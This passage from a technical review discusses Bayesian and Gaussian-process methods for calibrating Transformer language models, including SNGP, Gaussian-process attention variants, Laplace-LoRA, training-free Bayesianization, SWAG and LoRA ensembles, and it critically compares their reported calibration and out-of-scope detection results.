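The entries of $W$ are drawn from a standard Gaussian and those of $b$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, and both stay fixed during training. With many features, $\Phi(h)^\top\Phi(h')$ approximates $\kappa(h,h')$. This is again the weight-space view of a Gaussian process, with $D$ random cosines as the basis functions and a standard Gaussian prior on each $\beta_k$.

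Gradient descent finds the MAP estimate of $\beta_k$ together with the rest of the network. A Laplace approximation then supplies the spread:

$$\Sigma_k^{-1}=I+\sum_i p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top,\qquad \text{variance of logit}_k=\Phi(h)^\top\Sigma_k\Phi(h),$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives class $k$ on training example $i$. To predict, SNGP runs the network once, draws ten sets of logits from the resulting Gaussians and averages their softmax probabilities. The draws add very little computation because they involve only the logits.

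If a training set consists of 40 copies of one input, and the model gives class $k$ a probability of 0.5 on each, the variance at a new input is $1-\frac{10}{11}\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the kernel value between the new input and the training input. The variance is 0.09 at the training input, 0.26 at $\kappa=0.9$ and 0.99 at $\kappa=0.1$, so it grows with distance as intended. But if the model is 99% confident on those 40 copies, the variance at the training input is 0.72. Once a model is confident, the loss hardly changes with the logit, so each example only weakly constrains the logit's exact value. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can therefore be weak in a classifier that fits its training data well.

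The size of the variance also depends on a constant that the user sets. With the prior as written, the variance cannot exceed about 1, and averaging over a variance of 1 divides the logit in a yes/no question by only 1.18. In their experiments, however, Liu and colleagues start the running estimate of $\Sigma_k^{-1}$ at 0.001 times the identity matrix, which allows variances of 1,000 or more far from the data. Averaging over a variance of 1,000 divides the logit by about 20.

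### Keeping distances intact

The output layer receives only the final hidden vectors. If the network maps a question about pizza and one about rain to the same vector, any output layer will give both the same prediction and uncertainty. SNGP is therefore designed so that the hidden layers roughly preserve distances between inputs.

Most of a Transformer consists of residual blocks, which compute $x+g(x)$. If $g$ stretches the distance between any two inputs by at most a factor $\alpha<1$, the block multiplies distances by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. Spectral normalisation enforces such a limit by estimating the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector and scaling the matrix down when that factor exceeds a chosen bound.

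The guarantee becomes very weak in a deep network. With $\alpha=0.95$ and 12 blocks, distances can shrink by a factor of $0.05^{12}$, or about $2\times10^{-16}$, and grow by a factor of 3,000, so the guarantee rules out little beyond a complete collapse. Liu and colleagues set the bound at 6 for their image classifier because a tighter bound hurt accuracy, but the theorem no longer applies at that value. They acknowledge that some other mechanism may be at work.

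### The test on out-of-scope requests

To test SNGP on text, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on CLINC OOS, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. It has 150 kinds of request with 150 sentences each, plus 1,500 requests that belong to none of them. They trained the models only on the 150 known kinds, then tested how well the models flagged the other requests as unfamiliar. The detection score in the table is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

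| Method | ECE | NLL | Detection of out-of-scope requests | Milliseconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.024 | 3.56 | 0.757 | 10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 runs | 0.021 | 1.66 | 0.799 | 86 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 0.013 | 1.06 | 0.862 | 84 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.037 | 3.57 | 0.733 | 17 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 0.075 | 3.59 | 0.831 | 19 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.014 | 1.22 | 0.880 | 17 |

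SNGP detected out-of-scope requests better than the ensemble did, in a fifth of the running time. Its AUROC on this task was 0.969, against 0.897 for the point estimate. The comparison did not include temperature scaling. A single fitted temperature might have matched SNGP's ECE, but probably not its detection score, because it applies the same scaling to familiar and unfamiliar requests.

It is less clear why SNGP works here. The Gaussian-process layer alone tripled the ECE, and adding spectral normalisation brought it down to 0.014. Liu and colleagues normalised only one layer of BERT, the dense "pooler" that produces the sentence's summary vector, because they found that pretraining already preserved distances well enough in the Transformer blocks. But the pooler has no residual path, so the theorem does not cover it. Perhaps the bound helps by keeping the final vectors from spreading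 too far apart for the kernel to relate them.

The training schedules also differed, with SNGP trained for 40 epochs and the original BERT model for 150 at twice the step size. Longer training on a small dataset tends to make a classifier overconfident, so some of the improvement over the point estimate may come from stopping earlier.

In 2022, Dustin Tran and colleagues applied the Gaussian-process output layer to T5, a pretrained model that reads and writes text. Their system, Plex, combined the layer with an efficient form of ensembling.

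### Attention as regression

An attention layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to produce a query, a key and a value. The output for a token is an average of all the values, weighted towards those whose keys resemble the token's query.

Attention closely resembles regression. Mahfoozi and colleagues treat the keys as training inputs, the values as noisy observations at those inputs, and the queries as test inputs. If the vector $\mathbf v$ holds one coordinate of the values and $\mathbf f$ holds the unknown function values at the queries, then the two are jointly Gaussian under a Gaussian process. The covariance of $\mathbf v$ is $K_{KK}+\sigma^2I$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and the covariance of $\mathbf f$ with $\mathbf v$ is $K_{QK}$.

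Now choose a matrix $B$ so that the remainder $\mathbf f-B\mathbf v$ is uncorrelated with $\mathbf v$. This requires $K_{QK}-B(K_{KK}+\sigma^2I)=0$, which gives

$$B=K_{QK}(K_{KK}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}.$$

Uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent, so observing $\mathbf v$ reveals nothing about the remainder. Given $\mathbf v$, the attention output therefore has

$$\text{mean}=B\mathbf v,\qquad \text{covariance}=K_{QQ}-BK_{KQ}.$$

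The matrix $B$ serves as the attention weights, and the covariance is not available from ordinary attention. But inverting $K_{KK}+\sigma^2I$ takes time proportional to the cube of the sequence length, so a text eight times as long takes 512 times as much work, compared with 64 times for ordinary attention.

A covariance must also be symmetric, which forces queries and keys to use the same matrix, $W_Q=W_K$. Any two tokens then give each other equal weight. This restricts a language model because the relationship between words is often unequal. In "the cat washed itself", "cat" matters more for interpreting "itself" than "itself" does for interpreting "cat".

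The output variance is also, on its own, a poor measure of unfamiliarity, because the "training inputs" in this regression are the tokens of the same sentence, not the text the model learned from. When queries and keys are the same, every query coincides with one of the keys, so the regression always has an observation at the query point. With prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.25, the output variance can never exceed $0.25/1.25=0.2$. A token that resembles nothing else in its sentence has variance 0.20, and one with a single neighbour at kernel value 0.5 has variance 0.19. The same limit applies to a sentence made entirely of words absent from the training text.

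### Sparse attention with global keys

Chen and Li (2023), in *Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes*, address both how much computation the variance requires and what it means. Their method, sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA), builds on a standard approximation that summarises a dataset with a small number of inducing points. These are chosen inputs $Z$, and the function values at $Z$ have an approximate posterior with mean $\mathbf m$ and covariance $S$. The posterior mean at other inputs $X$ is $K_{XZ}K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mathbf m$.

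Chen and Li use the queries as $X$ and the keys as $Z$, and treat the layer's values $\mathbf v$ as $K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mathbf m$. The mean becomes $K_{QK}\mathbf v$, which is attention with a kernel in place of the softmax and requires no matrix inverse. The variance still contains $K_{ZZ}^{-1}$, which changes with every input sentence.

So they add a set of global keys $G$, which training adjusts and all sentences share, and compute the variance from these alone:

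$$\Sigma=K_{QQ}-K_{QG}K_{GG}^{-1}\,(K_{GG}-S_G)\,K_{GG}^{-1}K_{GQ}.$$

The inverse of $K_{GG}$ is the same for every input, so the model needs to compute it only once after training. For a fixed number of global keys, the remaining work grows with the square of the sequence length. The variance also becomes more useful, because the global keys summarise the training set rather than the current sentence. With one global key and $S_G=0.1$, the variance is $1-0.9\kappa^2$, which rises towards 1 for a token unlike anything in training. Chen and Li admit that it is hard to know what "unlike" means, since the network learns the vectors that the kernel compares.

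Every layer passes a random draw of its output to the next, and a prediction averages ten such passes. Chen and Li tested this on IMDB film reviews, with a single attention layer and 35,000 training reviews, and on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The CoLA model had two attention layers and 7,262 training sentences. All the methods below use the same kernel attention:

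| Method | IMDB NLL | IMDB ECE | CoLA NLL | CoLA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.320 | 0.052 | 2.01 | 0.264 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.299 | 0.029 | 0.91 | 0.211 |
| Laplace approximation on the last layer | 0.437 | 0.191 | 0.60 | 0.024 |
| SGPA | 0.282 | 0.022 | 0.91 | 0.208 |

On IMDB, SGPA was the best method, with 88.8% accuracy against 88.2% for the point estimate. On CoLA it did no better than dropout, and its NLL of 0.91 was worse than the 0.69 that comes from always giving both answers equal probability. Only the last-layer Laplace approximation had an NLL below 0.69 on CoLA, but it made calibration much worse on IMDB. A factorised Gaussian posterior over the weights had a higher NLL than SGPA on both tasks.

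The IMDB comparison with temperature scaling is doubtful because Chen and Li list the same NLL and ECE, to four decimal places, for the scaled and unscaled models. That would happen if the best temperature were exactly 1, which is unlikely for a model with an ECE of 0.052. They did not try temperature scaling on CoLA, where they had no validation set.

On CoLA, with five global keys per head, ten passes of SGPA took 28% longer than ten passes of dropout. On small images, with 32 global keys, SGPA took about four times as long as dropout for the same number of passes.

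### Separate queries and keys

SGPA keeps the restriction that $W_Q=W_K$. In 2024 Bui and colleagues removed it by modelling queries and keys as two different Gaussian processes, both correlated with a hidden third one. If $O$ denotes the inputs of the hidden process, the attention output is

$$K_{QO}(K_{OO}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\,K_{OK}(K_{KK}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf v .$$

Read from right to left, this is two regressions in a row. The first carries the values from the keys to the hidden process, and the second carries the result to the queries. Queries and keys don't have to share a matrix, but the calculation requires a second large matrix inverse. A sparse version helps, but when Mahfoozi and colleagues tested single attention layers on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, it ran out of memory beyond 512 tokens, compared with 1,024 for SGPA.

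Chen, Tao and colleagues (2024) handle asymmetric attention differently in *Self-Attention through Kernel-Eigen Pair Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes*. They decompose the attention matrix into its left and right singular vectors, so they need to invert only a diagonal matrix.

### Random features and linear cost

Mahfoozi and colleagues reduce the cost with the same kind of random features as SNGP. They approximate $K_{KK}$ by $\Phi_K\Phi_K^\top$, where $\Phi_K$ has a row for each token and $M$ columns of random cosines and sines. A matrix identity then moves the inverse from a table of tokens to a table of features:

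$$\text{mean}=\Phi_Q(\Phi_K^\top\Phi_K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\Phi_K^\top\mathbf v,$$

$$\text{covariance}=\sigma^2\,\Phi_Q(\Phi_K^\top\Phi_K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\Phi_Q^\top .$$

The matrix to invert is now $M\times M$ regardless of the text's length, so the work grows linearly with length. For 512 tokens and the 64 features that Mahfoozi and colleagues use, $LM^2$ is about 2 million, compared with 134 million for $L^3$. The formula for the mean is ridge regression, which the layer fits anew to the tokens of each sentence. Mahfoozi and colleagues built RFF-GPA, which uses shared queries and keys, and RFF-CGP, a correlated version without that restriction.

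Mahfoozi and colleagues describe the result as fully Bayesian, which is too generous, because $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are still point estimates. The frequencies of the cosines are random, but the approximate posterior over them is set equal to the prior, whose mean and variance are trained. This makes the KL penalty in the ELBO zero, so training only maximises the average fit under noise. They chose this because a more flexible posterior drifted back to the prior anyway and made training unstable. As with the random hidden outputs in the speech models, nothing makes this noise shrink as the training data grow, so it is hard to read as epistemic uncertainty.

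### The 2026 comparison on text

Mahfoozi and colleagues compared SNGP, SGPA and their own two designs with simpler methods on three text datasets. The tasks were to sort messages into 20 topics (20 Newsgroups), identify extremely one-sided news articles (Hyperpartisan), and classify film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2). All methods used the same Transformer design and training schedule, and the figures are averages over five runs.

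| Method | 20 Newsgroups NLL | 20 Newsgroups ECE | Hyperpartisan NLL | Hyperpartisan ECE | SST-2 NLL | SST-2 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 1.483 | 0.158 | 0.538 | 0.120 | 0.599 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.224 | 0.152 | 0.527 | 0.114 | 0.555 | 0.127 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.388 | 0.136 | 0.558 | 0.156 | 0.535 | 0.107 |
| SNGP | 1.381 | 0.156 | 0.511 | 0.122 | 0.641 | 0.132 |
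| SGPA | 1.291 | 0.134 | 0.548 | 0.136 | 0.592 | 0.127 |
| RFF-GPA | 1.316 | 0.130 | 0.501 | 0.123 | 0.546 | 0.105 |
| RFF-CGP | 1.643 | 0.137 | 0.415 | 0.111 | 0.532 | 0.101 |

RFF-CGP has the lowest ECE on SST-2, but dropout's is only 0.006 higher, well within the variation between runs. SGPA does no better than temperature scaling there. On 20 Newsgroups, temperature scaling has the best NLL, and RFF-CGP's is worse than the point estimate's. The clearest improvement from a Gaussian process is RFF-CGP's NLL of 0.415 on Hyperpartisan, though much of that improvement may come from higher accuracy, which rose from 74.4% to 81.5%. RFF-CGP's ECE on Hyperpartisan is 0.111, practically the same as the 0.114 from temperature scaling.

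SNGP barely changed ECE on any of the three datasets. This is consistent with the BERT result, since that experiment mainly succeeded at spotting unfamiliar requests, while these test sets come from the same source as the training data. The small change suggests that distance awareness adds little when the inputs are familiar.

Temperature scaling leaves surprisingly large errors here. On SST-2, this may be because the training set consists largely of fragments cut from longer sentences. Held-out fragments overlap with the ones used in training, so a temperature fitted to them would be too low for the complete sentences in the test set. Mahfoozi and colleagues note that temperature scaling can be combined with any of the other methods, but they did not test the combinations.

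The models were also tiny and had no pretraining. Each had five blocks with vectors of length 128, or about half a million weights excluding the word embeddings. Their accuracy on SST-2 was between 77% and 79%, while an ordinary fine-tuned BERT gets more than 90%. For reliable sentiment labels, a pretrained point estimate would help far more than any uncertainty method in the table.

### Obstacles to using pretrained models

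Gaussian-process attention is hard to combine with pretraining. Pretrained weights were learned with softmax attention and separate queries and keys, and a kernel layer computes attention differently. Chen and Li note that no pretrained model fits their method, and they lacked the resources to pretrain one. They also left text generation to future work. RFF-CGP lets queries and keys differ, but it also replaces the softmax, and Mahfoozi and colleagues tested it only on classification.

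A Gaussian-process output layer is much easier to add, as the BERT test shows, but it suits classification better than generation. The SNGP formula gives every class its own covariance matrix. With the 2,048 random features used for BERT, 150 classes need 629 million numbers, several times BERT's own parameter count. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 210 billion, so a next-word predictor would have to share one matrix among all tokens or use a cruder approximation. The rest of the network remains a point estimate, and the output layer can detect an unfamiliar input only if the pretrained features distinguish it from familiar ones.

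## Adding a posterior after fine-tuning

A posterior on a LoRA adapter leaves the pretrained network unchanged, so it avoids the main obstacle to Gaussian-process attention. The simplest methods don't change the fine-tuning either. They take a trained adapter, place a distribution around its weights and average predictions over that distribution. On multiple-choice questions, this makes adapters trained on little data much less overconfident and barely affects their accuracy. Fitting a single temperature achieves most of the same improvement.

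### Why small fine-tuning sets cause overconfidence

On a question with two options, the training loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the right option's logit minus the wrong option's. The loss is 0.127 when $m$ is 2, 0.018 when it is 4, and 0.0003 when it is 8. A model that already answers every training question correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss by increasing $m$. An adapter trained on a few hundred questions soon reaches this stage. If it then favors the wrong option on a new question by 8 logits, the NLL for that question is about 8.

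The effect is large in practice. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), Yang, Robeyns and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open 7-billion-weight model, on 640 Winogrande questions. It answered 67.4% of the test questions correctly, but its ECE of 0.312 implies an average confidence of nearly 0.99. Its NLL was 3.15, far worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving the two possible answers even odds on every question.

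Yang and colleagues see a stronger case for a posterior in fine-tuning than in pretraining, as Papamarkou and colleagues later did. They note that fine-tuning data is scarce, that large pretrained models already seem fairly well calibrated, and that fine-tuning is short enough to allow extra computation. With a rank-8 adapter on Llama-2-7B, the posterior covers only about 6 million weights.

### Laplace-LoRA step by step

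Their method, Laplace-LoRA, starts from an adapter trained in the standard way. They call its weights the MAP estimate, but they trained with a weight decay of zero, so the weights are a maximum likelihood estimate. They add the prior only after training, so it affects the width of the posterior but not its centre. In the one-weight example, this would centre the Gaussian at 1.0 instead of 0.8.

The next step is to measure the curvature of the loss. Even for 6 million weights, the full matrix of second derivatives would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues replace it with the Fisher information, which they compute from first derivatives, and treat each adapter matrix as a separate layer. For a layer with input $a$ and gradient $g$ with respect to its output, the Kronecker-factored approximation is

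$$F\approx N\;\overline{aa^\top}\otimes\overline{gg^\top},$$

where the bars denote averages over the $N$ training examples and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. An adapter matrix of size $8\times4096$ has 32,768 weights, so its full block would have about a billion entries. The two factors have 64 and 16.8 million. The larger is still as big as the frozen weight matrix, so Laplace-LoRA keeps only its leading directions, updating them as each new example arrives.

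This structure preserves correlations between weights in the same matrix. When Yang and colleagues kept only the diagonal of the curvature, as a factorised Gaussian would, the results were much less reliable. On the yes/no dataset BoolQ, the diagonal version had an ECE of 0.170, compared with 0.040 for the ordinary adapter. Choosing the prior on held-out data improved the diagonal version considerably.

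The covariance of the posterior is $\Sigma=(F+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $\lambda$ is the prior precision, the inverse of the prior variance. Laplace-LoRA chooses $\lambda$ by maximising an approximation to the marginal likelihood:

$$P(D)\approx P(D\mid\hat w)\,P(\hat w)\,(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}.$$

Here $\hat w$ is the trained adapter and $d$ is its number of weights. The marginal likelihood is low when the prior is very narrow, because the trained weights are then improbable, and when it is very wide, because the prior then spreads its probability over many weights that fit badly. In the one-weight example, the exact marginal likelihood is highest at a prior variance of 0.75. This calculation uses only the training set, so it needs no held-out labelled questions.

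The choice of $\lambda$ matters a lot for an overconfident adapter. As in SNGP, a training example's contribution to the curvature depends on $p(1-p)$. If the model gives all 640 answers a probability of 0.999, together they contribute about as much curvature as three answers at 0.5, other things being equal. The prior then largely determines the posterior's width.

To make predictions, Laplace-LoRA replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights:

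$$f_w(x)\approx f_{\hat w}(x)+J(x)\,(w-\hat w),\qquad \Lambda(x)=J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top .$$

The rows of $J(x)$ are the gradients of the answer logits with respect to the adapter weights. A Gaussian over the weights then gives a Gaussian over the logits, with the original logits as its mean and $\Lambda(x)$ as its covariance. As in SNGP, the method averages softmax probabilities over samples of the logits, so it never runs the network with sampled weights.

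Covariances between logits matter because raising all the logits equally does not change the answer. Suppose the mean logit for "yes" is 2 higher than for "no", and each logit has a variance of 4. If their correlation is 0.9, their difference has a variance of only 0.8, and the averaged probability of "yes" is about 0.85. Ignoring the correlation gives a variance of 8 and a probability of 0.73. Yang and colleagues found that sampling with the full covariance generally predicted better than three approximations that ignored these correlations.

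With two options, Laplace-LoRA therefore acts like the input-dependent temperature described earlier: apart from sampling error, it changes the confidence but not the answer.

### The multiple-choice protocol

Much of the evidence on Bayesian adapters relies on tests that Yang and colleagues set up and later papers reuse. The six tasks are a small and a medium version of Winogrande; ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which contain school science questions; OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science; and BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage. The prompt presents the question and its options, and the model answers with a single token, either a letter or "True" or "False". The measures are accuracy, ECE and NLL on the public validation split, which serves as the test set.

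The main comparison uses all the training data and stops after 5,000 steps of four questions each. This is about 31 passes through the small Winogrande set's 640 questions, 18 through ARC-Challenge's 1,119, and two through BoolQ's 9,427. The ordinary adapter's ECE on the three sets is 0.312, 0.310 and 0.040. So the comparison tests how well the methods repair heavily overtrained adapters more than how well they work after careful fine-tuning. Some test sets are also small. On the 299 ARC-Challenge questions, the sampling error in accuracy is nearly three percentage points.

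Averaged over the six datasets, the Llama-2-7B results are:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 76.1% | 0.198 | 1.76 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 runs | 76.1% | 0.188 | 1.58 |
| Ensemble of the last three checkpoints | 76.3% | 0.163 | 1.28 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 77.2% | 0.152 | 1.33 |
| Laplace-LoRA, last layer only | 76.1% | 0.158 | 0.97 |
| Laplace-LoRA, all adapter weights | 76.0% | 0.051 | 0.60 |

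Laplace-LoRA has the same accuracy as the ordinary adapter and by far the best calibration overall. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is the lowest on every dataset except BoolQ, where it is 0.021 and the checkpoint ensemble's is 0.012. Only the ensemble of separately trained adapters has noticeably higher accuracy.

### Laplace-LoRA against temperature scaling

Yang and colleagues ran a second comparison to include temperature scaling. They held out a fifth of the training data and used it to pick the best checkpoint, fit the temperature and choose the prior precision for Laplace-LoRA.

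| Dataset | ECE, ordinary | ECE, temperature | ECE, Laplace | NLL, ordinary | NLL, temperature | NLL, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 0.308 | 0.128 | 0.078 | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Winogrande, medium | 0.249 | 0.063 | 0.048 | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
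| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Laplace-LoRA has lower NLL than temperature scaling on all six datasets and lower ECE on five, but the margins are small. On average, temperature scaling alone achieves 97% of Laplace-LoRA's reduction in NLL and 88% of its reduction in ECE. Part of the remaining gain on ARC-Challenge may come from accuracy, which rose from 64.9% to 66.9%, a difference of about six questions.

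On the small Winogrande set, neither method's probabilities are very useful. A model that is right 67% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.67 has an NLL of 0.63, which is better than either method's. Holding out a fifth of the 640 questions leaves only 128 for fitting the temperature. Without a held-out set, Laplace-LoRA had an NLL of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.021 on the same test. The strongest argument for Laplace-LoRA over temperature scaling is that it can use every labelled example for training, though it needs 1–5% more memory.

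The last-layer method depends heavily on how the prior is chosen. When Yang and colleagues chose it by marginal likelihood, the last layer contributed very little uncertainty, and the method did poorly. When they chose it on held-out data, the last-layer version almost matched the full one, with an average ECE of 0.054 against 0.048. They explain that the held-out objective can widen the prior until the logits vary enough. Choosing the prior this way is useful, but it makes the method more like fitting a temperature and less like inferring which weights are uncertain.

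Tuning Laplace-LoRA by marginal likelihood does not always improve calibration. With Mistral-7B, Laplace-LoRA lowered NLL on ARC-Easy from 0.75 to 0.48 but raised ECE from 0.085 to 0.216, probably because it made the model underconfident. A later paper reran the Llama-2-7B experiment and found an ECE of 0.333 on ARC-Easy, compared with 0.054 in the original.

### Searching for the largest tolerable noise

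That rerun comes from *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper's method, TFB, needs no gradients. It adds random noise to a trained adapter and searches for the largest amount that hardly changes the adapter's performance.

The noise goes on the matrix $A$ of the update $BA$. The same update can be written with many different pairs of matrices, so TFB first puts it in a standard form. The singular value decomposition $B=U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^\top$ gives an equivalent pair

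$$B'=U\,\mathrm{diag}(d),\qquad A'=V^\top A .$$

Every entry in row $i$ of $A'$ then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma/d_i$. Multiplying by $B'$ scales row $i$ by $d_i$, which cancels the division. If $\sigma=0.004$ and the singular values $d_i$ are 2 and 0.5, the noise in the two rows has standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.008, but each row contributes noise of 0.004 to the full weight matrix. The posterior therefore has the same width in every direction the adapter can reach, and $\sigma$ alone sets this width for all layers.

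To find $\sigma$, TFB measures a loss on an "anchor" set before and after adding noise and solves

$$\max\ \sigma\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\ell(\sigma)-\ell(0)|\le\epsilon .$$

In the main experiments, the anchor set was 500 training questions labelled with the adapter's own answers, $\ell$ was NLL, and the tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.3% of the original NLL. A five-step binary search between 0.001 and 0.015 gave average values from 0.003 to 0.006. Varying the anchor set from 100 to 2,000 questions made little difference on ARC-Easy. TFB predicts by averaging the outputs of ten runs of the network, each with fresh noise.

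Shi and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a generalised form of variational inference, in which the KL penalty can have any positive weight. For each weight, some tolerance gives the same $\sigma$. The proof assumes that NLL is convex in $\sigma$ near zero and that the prior is a wider Gaussian centred on the trained adapter.

The theorem does not justify a tolerance of 0.3%. Suppose that noise raises the average NLL by $\frac12c\sigma^2$ and the prior is very wide. With $P$ noisy weights and $N$ training examples, maximising the ordinary ELBO amounts to minimising

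$$\frac12c\sigma^2-\frac PN\log\sigma .$$

The minimum is at $c\sigma^2=P/N$, where NLL has risen by $P/2N$. For a million weights and 640 examples, the rise is about 780 per question. This calculation suggests that a 0.3% tolerance gives a far narrower posterior than the ordinary ELBO would, although no real loss stays quadratic over such a range. TFB's posterior is therefore probably very cold, and its temperature depends on the tolerance the user chooses, not on Bayes' rule. In the Llama-2-7B experiments, Shi and colleagues used accuracy as the criterion instead and set the tolerance to 0.5% or 1%, depending on how far the adapter had overfitted.

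### What the added noise achieves

The main results use Llama-3.1-8B, with five passes through each training set. Shi and colleagues applied TFB both to ordinary adapters and to the mean weights from BLoB, a method that learns a posterior during fine-tuning. These are averages over the six datasets:

| Adapter | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.1% | 0.121 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary, with TFB | 85.4% | 0.091 | 0.55 |
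| BLoB mean weights | 85.6% | 0.091 | 0.49 |
| BLoB mean weights, with TFB | 85.8% | 0.044 | 0.39 |
| Ensemble of three ordinary adapters | 85.8% | 0.102 | 0.56 |

TFB consistently improves calibration and leaves accuracy almost unchanged, but the starting adapter matters as much as the noise TFB adds. BLoB's mean weights, without averaging, are as well calibrated as an ordinary adapter with TFB and have lower NLL.

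When Shi and colleagues trained one adapter on all six datasets for two passes, TFB reduced its ECE from 0.047 to 0.011. NLL barely changed, from 0.35 to 0.34, and accuracy fell slightly, from 86.7% to 86.5%. TFB reduced NLL much more on the small Winogrande set with Llama-2-7B, from 3.17 to 0.86, but that is still worse than giving both options equal probability.

### Noise scale and temperature

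Like temperature scaling, TFB chooses a single number and mainly lowers confidence. The difference is that the same weight noise affects some questions more than others. For small noise on a yes/no question, the standard deviation of the logit is about $\sigma\lVert g(x)\rVert$, where $g(x)$ is the logit's gradient with respect to the weights that the noise can reach. By the earlier approximation, averaging then acts like a temperature of

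$$T(x)\approx\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\sigma^2\lVert g(x)\rVert^2}.$$

As with any posterior, this beats a single temperature only if the model is wrong more often where its logits vary more. There is a stronger theoretical reason to expect this pattern with Laplace-LoRA than with TFB, because Laplace-LoRA's posterior is wider in directions that the training data leave uncertain. The training set affects the width of TFB's posterior only through the overall noise scale.

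The two methods also need different data. An overfitted adapter answers almost all its training questions correctly, so a temperature fitted to them would leave it overconfident or make it more so. TFB can use training questions, even unlabelled ones, because it measures the adapter's sensitivity to noise rather than whether its confidence is justified. Its search therefore does not optimize calibration, which depends on choosing a suitable tolerance.

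Shi and colleagues did not use temperature scaling as a baseline, and their main results report accuracy, ECE and NLL but not AUROC. Their experiments therefore show that TFB reduces overconfidence, but not that adjusting confidence question by question is better than using a single temperature for every question. Fitting a temperature to the same adapters and comparing the two methods' NLL and AUROC would test this directly.

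### Weight averages from the training path

Another way to get a posterior is to record the weights during ordinary training. In *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) trained LoRA adapters at a constant learning rate and collected the weights about once per epoch. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) uses the mean of the collected weights as a point estimate. The Gaussian version, SWAG, also estimates a covariance from their spread and averages predictions over 15 sampled sets of weights. The spread depends partly on the learning rate, so it is only loosely related to the width of the true posterior.

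SWA and SWAG share the same mean, which makes it possible to separate the effect of averaging weights from that of sampling. The versions called "Multi" combine five separately trained runs. On the two ARC datasets with Llama-2-7B, the results were:

| Method | ARC-Easy accuracy | ARC-Easy NLL | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Challenge NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 78.3% | 0.68 | 57.8% | 1.14 |
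| Ensemble of five adapters | 77.5% | 0.67 | 57.6% | 1.08 |
| SWA | 82.7% | 1.06 | 63.5% | 1.87 |
| SWAG | 80.9% | 0.62 | 62.3% | 1.12 |
| MultiSWA | 83.7% | 0.74 | 67.3% | 1.19 |
| MultiSWAG | 83.7% | 0.53 | 66.5% | 0.91 |

Averaging the weights (SWA) raises accuracy but makes NLL much worse. Sampling around the average returns NLL to about the ordinary adapter's level or slightly below, but lowers accuracy by a point or two. Compared with the ordinary adapter, a single SWAG posterior therefore mostly improves accuracy, and its sampling mainly corrects overconfidence that SWA introduced. Combining five runs improves both accuracy and NLL.

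The accuracy gains may partly reflect a weak baseline. The ordinary adapter of Yang and colleagues reached 84.7% on ARC-Easy and 66.3% on ARC-Challenge, about as high as MultiSWAG. Longer training also tends to produce higher accuracy with worse NLL. Onal and colleagues copied their Laplace-LoRA results from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the method, so their finding that MultiSWAG is competitive with Laplace-LoRA does not come from a controlled comparison.

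### Ensembles of adapters

Training several adapters from different random seeds is practical because they can share one copy of the pretrained model. Xi Wang and colleagues proposed such LoRA ensembles in 2023. Yang and colleagues found that using three adapters raised average accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered ECE from 0.198 to 0.152. Shi and colleagues found smaller improvements with three adapters, and Onal and colleagues found almost none with five.

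Deep ensembles usually help image classifiers more than this. Adapters' predictions probably differ less because the adapters start from the same pretrained network and train on the same few questions. On the small Winogrande set, Yang and colleagues' ensemble still had an NLL of 2.46, far above the 0.68 for one adapter with a fitted temperature. None of the three papers fitted a temperature to the ensemble's averaged predictions, though doing so could have improved calibration while keeping the ensemble's higher accuracy.

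## Learning the posterior during fine-tuning

Laplace-LoRA and TFB add a spread around the weights of a finished adapter. If that adapter has overfitted, the posterior mean is still the overfitted weights. Variational inference can instead learn the mean and the spread together, so noise during training also affects the mean. On multiple-choice questions, this makes adapters much better calibrated than ordinary ones and about as accurate. But much of the benefit comes from the better mean, and the published comparisons often omit temperature scaling or train the Bayesian method under different settings than the baseline.

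### BLoB: a random matrix A

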